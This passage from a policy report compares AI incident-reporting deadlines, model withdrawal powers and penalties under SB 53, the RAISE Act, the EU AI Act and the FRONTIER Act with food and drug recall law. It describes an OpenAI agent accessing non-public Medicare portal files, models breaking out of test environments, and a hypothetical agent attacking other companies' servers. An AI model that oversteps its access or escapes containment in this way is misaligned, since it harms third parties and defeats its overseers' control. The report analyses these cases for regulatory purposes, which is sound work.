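New York's original rule was broader. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it covered any event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as unauthorised access to its weights or autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. Legislators repealed that text in the amendment that produced the current version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

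The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the same four categories but drops the requirement that stolen weights or loss of control cause death or injury. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay about the bill by a writer who isn't a lawyer, reads "loss of control" as including any model that breaks out of its test environment. The bill doesn't define the phrase, so this reading is plausible but uncertain.

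In the EU, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU act requires developers to report these incidents "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

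| Law or bill | When the clock starts | Time allowed | Who gets the report | Near misses | Internal incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | When the developer discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Only some deception by a model | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | When the developer determines that an incident happened or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Only some deception by a model | Yes |
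| EU AI Act and code of practice | When the developer becomes aware | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and national authorities | Mostly no, apart from serious security breaches | Probably, since the code covers a model's whole life |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | When the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Under secretary of commerce | Stolen weights, loss of control and some deception | Yes |

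The three American measures also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under California's and New York's laws, developers send that report to whichever authority is appropriate for the incident, and under the FRONTIER Act they send it to a law enforcement agency.

When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how many days it lasts. A company that has spent a month investigating a strange log could argue in California that it hasn't yet discovered an incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the period would start once the company had good reason to believe an incident had happened. This is closer to the drug rule, which requires a company to report before it knows the cause.

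Two other House bills would add separate channels for reporting incidents. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would send reports to the secretary of commerce. The AI Kill Switch Act, which excludes incidents during structured testing, would send them to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast.

A broad definition of a reportable incident could bring a regulator more reports than it can handle. The same essay on the FRONTIER Act argues that no networked environment is truly secure, which would make escapes from tests fairly common. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the separate problem of delay in its comments on a federal framework. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still had not settled on a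 definition of the incidents it covers.

Drug law handles the large number of reports by setting a short deadline for urgent cases and collecting routine ones in a periodic summary. AI laws could require a report within days when a model gets into somebody else's computers or its weights are stolen, and require a quarterly table of minor escapes that the developer contained. New York's law already requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so they could submit the table the same way.

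Outsiders will see very little of what developers report. Incident reports in California and New York are exempt from public records laws, and the states will publish only anonymous, aggregated information, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. The FDA removes patients' names from its side-effect reports but publishes the drug each report concerns, so anyone can calculate a reporting ratio. If California received only two reports in a year, it would struggle to publish anything useful without revealing which developers were involved.

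### An Australian government portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, running on an internal model, opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and Australian ministers called the impact minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

OpenAI found the incident in August, during a review of past agent runs. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out as a timeline, show that its security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the event to the email. (It was already 19 June in Australia,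 so the count is 83 days in local time.)

The table assumes that each rule applied to the model and that each time limit began on 12 August, the latest date on which OpenAI could have learned of the incident.

| Rule | Report due | Days from deadline to the email | Whether the incident would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 27 August | 14 | Almost certainly not, because nobody was hurt |
| RAISE Act | 15 August | 26 | Almost certainly not, for the same reason |
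| RAISE Act, original text | 15 August | 26 | Possibly, as behaviour nobody had requested |
| FRONTIER Act | 15 August | 26 | Probably, if "loss of control" includes an agent that gets around blocks |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 24 | Doubtful, since the impact was minor and outside the EU |

OpenAI would have missed every deadline if it had waited to report to the regulator until it wrote to Australia. But the two state laws, which have the clearest definitions, would not have required a report.

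None of these rules would have shortened the 55 days between the event and 12 August, because each deadline runs only from when the developer learns of an incident. A developer that never reads its agents' logs could avoid triggering the deadline. Drug companies must keep written procedures for collecting and promptly reviewing reports of side effects. An AI law could similarly require developers to check the logs of agents with internet access within, say, a week.

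The reports would also have gone to officials in California, New York, Washington or Brussels. None of the rules requires the developer to tell the organisation whose computers its model entered, even though that organisation most needs to know. The food registry's power to make a company warn its customers would be worth copying here.

Australia was slow too. Staff checked the public inbox once a day and opened OpenAI's email about 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. A short reporting deadline achieves little if the report goes to an inbox that isn't closely monitored.

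Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes OpenAI saying in September that it was "past time" to define when and how to share such incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI had already signed the EU code, with its five-day and 15-day deadlines. OpenAI's call for a standard was still reasonable, because the code covers serious harm and security breaches, and much strange model behaviour involves neither.

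OpenAI published its own framework on 16 September with six reports, none of which covered the Australian case. Incidents that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", which would explain the omission, according to Tom's Hardware. It is sensible to wait until the owner of the affected system has fixed a weakness before telling the public, but that doesn't explain a delay in telling the owner.

### How food and drug recalls work

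The FDA sorts recalls into three classes. A Class I recall involves a reasonable chance of death or serious harm, such as botulism in canned food. In Class II, the harm is likely to be temporary, or serious harm is unlikely. In Class III, the product breaks a rule but probably won't hurt anyone. Companies start nearly all recalls themselves, sometimes at the FDA's request.

Since 2011 the FDA has been able to order a food recall, but only for the most serious hazards and after giving the company a chance to act. It first did so in 2018, over salmonella in products made from the kratom plant. It still can't order a recall of most drugs. It can seize them, warn the public or withdraw approval, but a company that objects can greatly delay withdrawal. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, failed a large trial in 2019 but kept its approval until April 2023.

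If a drug poses an imminent hazard, the US health secretary can suspend its approval immediately. A secretary has done this only once, in 1977, for phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood.

### Taking back a hosted model

Companies can withdraw a hosted model far more quickly than a drug, because customers never have a copy. The developer can switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, return to an earlier version, tighten a filter or remove one feature, such as the ability to browse the web. But the developer still has the weights and can keep using the model internally, so a useful withdrawal order has to cover internal use too. Code the model has already written for customers also stays in their software.

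The EU act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give state officials no equivalent power. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

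The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed American procedure. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, renewable only after a fresh finding. The order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

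An order could also be limited to certain users or purposes. Suppose hospitals rely on Alder-2, the invented model from earlier examples, and its coding agents start attacking other companies' servers. The secretary could ban the agents but let hospitals keep using the model, much as the FDA sometimes keeps a risky drug available to patients who have no alternative.

The order would automatically cover fine-tuned versions of Alder-2 and any model that a company bound by the order later trained largely on Alder-2's outputs. If Alder had distilled a small model from Alder-2 the week before the order, the secretary would have to name that model for the order to cover it, and would need provenance records to know that it existed.

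The main weakness of this power is its high threshold. An imminent catastrophic risk means a threat to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property, so the secretary couldn't suspend a model that repeatedly broke into government websites but did little damage. The FDA can order a food recall when a product threatens a single person's life. An AI regulator should at least be able to order a temporary fix, such as cutting an agent's internet access, after a smaller incident.

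### Models with published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA language model on condition that they not pass it on. Within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to take copies down, and some did, but anyone who had downloaded the files could keep using them.

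A FRONTIER Act order would do little about those copies. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. It would probably not bind someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the model.

A regulator could still slow the model's spread. It could order the developer to remove its official copy, stop releasing updates that make the model more dangerous, and warn known users. If the law gave it power over other companies, it could order websites that share models to delete the files and cloud companies to stop running them. The developer could supply a digital fingerprint to help these companies recognise copies. But changing even one parameter changes an ordinary fingerprint, so they would also need a way to detect modified copies.

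Protecting possible victims may do more good than tracking down copies of a recalled model. If the model is good at finding a certain kind of software flaw, the regulator could have the developer run it on widely used programs and send the results to the people who maintain them. If the danger is biological, officials could ask companies that make DNA to order to screen orders for particular sequences. These measures would help even against users who never hear of the recall.

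The regulator would have much more control if it acted before the weights were public. It could require the developer to offer the model as a hosted service for six months first, and to publish the weights only if the incident reports raised no serious concern. This would delay researchers and small companies that need their own copy. The trial would also be imperfect, because the hosted model would have safeguards that people who download the weights can remove.

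## Penalties and enforcement

A reporting deadline or a withdrawal order works only if ignoring it is worse for a company than obeying it. Sanctions under American food and drug law range from warning letters to prison sentences. AI laws rely mainly on fines, and the fines in the American statutes are small compared with what a company earns from a leading model.

### From warning letters to prison

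The FDA often starts with a warning letter, in which it describes the violations and asks how the company will fix them. The letter imposes no penalty, but the FDA publishes it, so customers and investors can read it. The agency may also refuse to approve new drugs from the same factory until the company has dealt with the problems.

If dangerous or mislabelled goods are already in a warehouse, the government can ask a federal court to have marshals seize them. The case is formally against the goods, as in *United States v. 95 Barrels (More or Less) Alleged Apple Cider Vinegar* (1924), where the Supreme Court found the label misleading because the maker had used dried apples. An injunction can close the whole factory until the company meets the court's conditions, which companies usually negotiate in a settlement called a consent decree. In 2002 the drug company Schering-Plough agreed to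 pay $500 million under a consent decree because of poor manufacturing.

The FDA can impose civil fines itself only for certain violations, including many involving medical devices. The largest payments come from cases that the Justice Department brings. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion and pleaded guilty to charges that included withholding safety data on the diabetes drug Avandia from the FDA. The *New York Times* reported that the three main drugs in the case had brought in about $28 billion during the years the case covered.

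Debarment keeps people or companies out of the drug business. In the late 1980s, investigators found that generic drug makers had bribed FDA staff and faked test samples. Congress responded with a 1992 law that requires the FDA to permanently bar anyone convicted of a federal felony connected with drug approval from working for a company that has or wants an approved drug. The FDA can also bar companies from applying to sell generics. If the problem is the drug itself, the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval.

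Prosecution is the last resort. In 2015 a judge sentenced Stewart Parnell, the head of the Peanut Corporation of America, to 28 years in prison for fraud and knowingly shipping contaminated food. The evidence against him included his own emails.

### Convicting executives who did not know

Prosecutors had to prove that Parnell knew what he was doing, but food and drug law also allows them to convict an executive without proving knowledge or intent. The leading case concerns John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors found rats in Acme's Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and wrote to Park about it. He asked his staff, who told him that the responsible manager was taking care of the problem. The inspectors found signs of rats again in March 1972.

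Park argued that the president of such a large company had to rely on others to keep warehouses clean. In 1975 the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold his conviction, for which he had been fined $250. Prosecutors had to show that he had the authority and responsibility to prevent or promptly correct the violation and had not done so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

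The Court reasoned that people who choose to run a food business can protect customers, who can't inspect the warehouse themselves. The rule also prevents executives from escaping punishment by deliberately keeping themselves uninformed. A first offence without intent is a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of a year in prison. In 2015 two executives of an Iowa egg company each received three months in prison after salmonella in its eggs made thousands of people ill, although the executives said they hadn't known the eggs were contaminated.

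The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, allows up to ten years in prison, but only for someone who wilfully violates an emergency order or directs another person to do so. An executive who never asked whether the company was following its safety framework would face no criminal charge under the bill.

The Park rule would best suit AI duties that a chief executive can make sure are carried out, such as filing a report, running a required test or reading the logs. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model won't do something dangerous, so convicting an executive whenever it did would punish bad luck as well as neglect. A sensible version would cover failures to carry out specific procedures and keep the same defence for people who could not have prevented the failure.

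### What the AI laws punish

The EU fine in this table is the one for general-purpose models. The New York figures come from AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it | Can private parties sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | The act creates no claim for damages, but companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office |
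| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | Only employees, over retaliation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for not filing a disclosure statement | State attorney general | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same amounts as New York | State attorney general; a state agency imposes the daily penalty | No |
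| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for not registering; $10 million per violation per day for breaking an emergency order | U.S. attorney general; state attorneys general can opt in, except for emergency orders | Not to collect penalties; injured people can sue a licensed verifier for wilful misconduct |

The laws mostly punish failures of paperwork and procedure.

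| Law or bill | Missing report | False statement | Breach of the developer's own plan | Harm itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, in answers to the Commission | Not in itself | No, but failing to limit systemic risks is punishable |
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith | Yes | No |
| RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | Probably, since New York adopted much of California's wording | No |
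| SB 315 | Yes, and a missing audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, and a missing audit | Yes, in registration details, in follow-up reports to the government after an assessment (if material) and in public reports on a model (if made knowingly) | Yes | No |

New York and California both began with much higher penalties. New York's original penalty section, which Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) still reproduces, allowed fines of up to $10 million, or up to $30 million for repeat violations. The California State Assembly analysis of September 2025 lists a cut from $10 million to $1 million among the changes to SB 53.

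AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also has a gap in its penalties. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty section applies only to large ones. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no revenue would therefore have to report an incident but face no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* also limits its main penalties to large developers. The FRONTIER Act would fine frontier developers of any size for breaking its transparency and reporting rules.

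Victims would have to sue under ordinary law, for example for negligence. In the drug industry, such lawsuits can cost a company more than any action by the FDA. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits over Vioxx. A patient can usually show which drug she took, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the New York and Illinois statutes expressly bar private lawsuits, while California's does not. This leaves enforcement to attorneys general, who have many other duties. The FRONTIER Act would give them some help by letting licensed verifiers refer violations to them. It would also let a state sue if the federal government did not act, although a federal case over the same violations would pause the state's case.

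### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money obeys a rule when the expected fine is greater than what it would gain by breaking the rule:

p × F > G

In this formula, p is the probability that the authorities detect and punish the breach, F is the fine and G is the gain.

Suppose Alder, the invented developer, has promised in its safety framework to run a month of tests before each release. Its new model will earn $5 billion a year, so skipping the tests and launching a month early would bring in about $417 million. If fines are capped at $1 million per violation, a single fine would not deter Alder even if it were certain to be caught. A state would have to prove 417 separate violations to cancel out the gain.

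A fine based on turnover comes closer to deterring Alder. If Alder's worldwide turnover is $20 billion, the maximum fine of 3 per cent is $600 million, which deters if the probability of punishment is above 69 per cent. If the model is Alder's only product and the company's turnover is $5 billion, the maximum fine falls to $150 million, which again would not deter Alder even if punishment were certain.

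The required rate depends on how much of the company's business the model represents. Let T be the company's annual turnover and s the share that comes from the model. A month's sales are sT/12 and the maximum fine is 0.03T, so:

p > (sT/12) ÷ 0.03T = s/0.36

The largest possible fine and the revenue a company would lose by delaying a model both rise with turnover, so the strength of the deterrent depends on the model's share of turnover, not the company's size. If a model provides a quarter of turnover, regulators would have to detect 69 per cent of violations for the fine to outweigh the gain from avoiding a month's delay. If it provides more than 36 per cent, avoiding the delay is worth more than the largest possible fine. The EU's fine is therefore a stronger deterrent for Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, than for a company that sells little besides its latest model.

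These figures overstate the temptation, because Alder would have costs to pay and might recover some of the delayed sales later. Many breaches also save a company much less than a month's sales. The table also includes a company that saves $200,000 by not writing a required report.

| Maximum fine | Detection rate needed for a gain of $417 million | Detection rate needed for a saving of $200,000 |
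|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation: $1 million | No rate is enough | 20% |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 30 days: $30 million | No rate is enough | 0.7% |
| EU, turnover of $5 billion: $150 million | No rate is enough | 0.13% |
| EU, turnover of $20 billion: $600 million | 69% | 0.03% |

California's penalty cap is probably high enough to make companies publish their documents, since anyone can check whether a developer's framework is on its website. But it is far too low to make a company delay a valuable launch if money is the only consideration. Bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits also discourage breaches, but lawmakers can't rely on them to secure a long delay.

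Suspending sales is a stronger deterrent because the cost rises with the product's value. If a breach gains Alder one month of sales, a suspension of k months deters it when the chance of detection is above 1/k. A six-month suspension would need a detection rate of only 17 per cent. If a model earns $5 billion a year, a suspension of about two weeks, as long as Fable 5 was offline in June, would cost its developer about $192 million, or 192 times the maximum fine under SB 53.

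Suspensions also hurt customers. In 2022 an infant formula factory in Michigan closed over safety problems, which made a national shortage much worse, and officials soon came under pressure to reopen the factory. In 2009 prosecutors had a similar worry about Pfizer, which had illegally promoted a painkiller. A conviction could have excluded the company from Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes that pay for many Americans' medicines. The government instead accepted a guilty plea from a Pfizer subsidiary, and Pfizer kept its access to the programmes.

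An AI regulator could be just as reluctant to suspend a model that hospitals or the armed forces depend on. The threat of suspension is more believable when customers can switch to a competitor, which is easier with chatbots than with a patented medicine. A regulator could also suspend new sales while letting existing customers keep using the model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that ignored an emergency order would owe up to $10 million a day for each violation, while Alder's model would earn about $13.7 million a day. The bill makes up for this by letting the attorney general obtain a court order and by exposing executives to prison sentences. For a developer of Alder's size, these measures matter more than the fine.

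### A disclosure law without fines

US clinical trial law is a good test of what happens when a government requires transparency but doesn't punish those who ignore it. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the main data. Sponsors that don't comply within 30 days of a formal notice can be fined up to $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation.

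DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), researchers at Oxford, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had met the deadline for 41 per cent of them. By September 2019, sponsors had reported results for 64 per cent, on time or late, but compliance had stopped improving in the middle of 2018. Drug companies did better than universities and hospitals, probably because many companies employ people to handle reporting duties. The researchers found no sign that the government had fined anybody.

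The federal government also had trouble getting researchers it funded to report trial results. In 2022 the health department's inspector general examined 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, with results due in 2019 or 2020. Researchers had submitted results on time for 35, late for 12 and not at all for 25. The institutes continued to fund researchers who had failed to report.

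Compliance later improved, and by 2024 the Oxford group's online tracker showed that roughly three-quarters of the trials required to report results had done so. The FDA did not send its first formal notice, to Acceleron, until April 2021, and by 2025 it had not collected a fine. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross reported in 2021 that the agency had sent fewer than 60 preliminary letters, but that most recipients then submitted their results.

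A computer program can detect breaches by comparing the due dates with the website, but the government didn't act on most of the breaches it could see. A few dozen letters got good results at almost no cost, so an AI regulator should probably begin by writing to every developer that misses a deadline, and fine those that don't reply. But this works only for documents that outsiders know should exist, which excludes reports of incidents that a developer has kept secret.

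### AI enforcement so far

The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. Its basic tool is a request for information, which must state the reason and a deadline. The Commission can fine a developer for a misleading answer as well as for the original breach. It can also evaluate a model or require safety measures. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply, so a large fine was never likely in the first few months.

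Reuters reported on 30 September that an official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer protection agency, had confirmed an industry-wide investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The FTC can act against deceptive claims about a product, which could include claims about its safety. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception unless the company has also broken a specific rule, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek fines if the company violates that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 privacy order.

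An early test of California's SB 53, in February 2026, showed how hard it can be to enforce a developer's safety commitments when the developer can also interpret them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, and therefore the law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk in hacking, and the group said the framework required safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developer. OpenAI replied that these were necessary only if a model could also act independently for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. *Fortune*, which reported the dispute, said the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

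An older Texas case involved more specific claims. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI tool that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this was probably false. In a 2024 settlement, the company agreed to disclose how it calculated such figures, but it paid no fine and denied wrongdoing. By the 3/n rule, it would have needed about 300,000 summaries without a serious error to support its claim.

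New York's act, which takes effect in January 2027, may have a weakness in its enforcement. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, developers send incident reports to an office in the Department of Financial Services, but the attorney general brings the cases. The office must consider passing reports to the attorney general "as appropriate", but it doesn't have to pass them on.

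### Penalties and candid reporting

Heavy penalties may lead companies to report less. An incident report can reveal that a developer broke its own framework, so an honest report may be the main evidence against it. Suppose a regulator would fine a developer R after a voluntary report and C if it discovered a cover-up, and the chance of discovery is p. The developer saves money by reporting only if:

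R < p × C

If the regulator discovers one cover-up in ten, the fine for hiding a breach has to be more than ten times the fine for admitting it to deter cover-ups. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million both for breaching the framework and for failing to report an incident. Even if a discovered cover-up brought both maximum fines, the expected cost of hiding would be $200,000, so a developer that expected to pay more than that after reporting would have a reason to stay silent.

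A safe harbour reduces or removes the penalty for people who report their own violations. American aviation has had one since the 1970s. Pilots send reports of mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could similarly waive a developer's first fine if the developer reported the breach promptly and fully, but not if it lied or committed the breach deliberately. SB 53's good-faith exception covers honest mistakes in a developer's statements, but doesn't reduce the penalty for a developer that reports its own breach.

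The FRONTIER Act strongly protects the licensed organisations that assess the largest developers. People can sue them over a catastrophe only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations might accept the work without some protection. But the Act would protect a careless assessor almost as well as a careful one, so the threat of losing its licence would have to be an assessor's main incentive to do the work properly.

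### Whistleblowers

Employees who report wrongdoing make violations more likely to be detected, even if the fine stays the same. SB 53 bans frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities or a manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can ask a court to block the retaliation, and if she wins, the company may have to pay her legal costs.

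Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally share the reports with directors each quarter. Illinois has a similar requirement. These requirements should make it harder for a board to claim that nobody told it about a problem.

California's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can rely on the state's general whistleblower law if they report a violation, but they may have no protection if they report a serious danger that involves no violation. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, according to the California State Assembly. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection, although it would let members of the public report incidents confidentially.

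Drug companies are more at risk of being exposed by their own staff than AI developers are, because American law rewards people who expose fraud against the government. Dinesh Thakur, a former executive at the Indian company Ranbaxy, revealed that it had invented test data for its generic drugs. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty and paid $500 million in 2013, and Thakur received about $48 million. None of the AI measures in the tables offers such a reward. A percentage of a $1 million fine would poorly compensate a well-paid engineer for risking their career, so rewards would make sense only if fines were much larger.

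### Whether penalties favour large companies

A fixed fine is a greater burden for a small company than for a large one. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.005 per cent for one that earns $20 billion. Setting the fine as a percentage of revenue removes most of this difference. The EU's maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount still sets the maximum for companies with turnover below €500 million. However, the Commission must keep each fine proportionate.

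The objection applies weakly to the current state laws, whose main penalties apply to large developers. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state's House unanimously. The simpler explanation for their support is that they already published safety frameworks and had little to fear from a $1 million fine. Critics could instead see it as evidence that big companies welcome rules that burden their rivals, but few of those rivals earn enough to face the penalties.

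If the maximum fine were a percentage of revenue, a developer with no sales would pay nothing. The law could instead base the maximum on revenue or spending on AI, whichever is larger. At 3 per cent, a laboratory that spent $2 billion a year on AI and sold nothing would face a maximum fine of $60 million.
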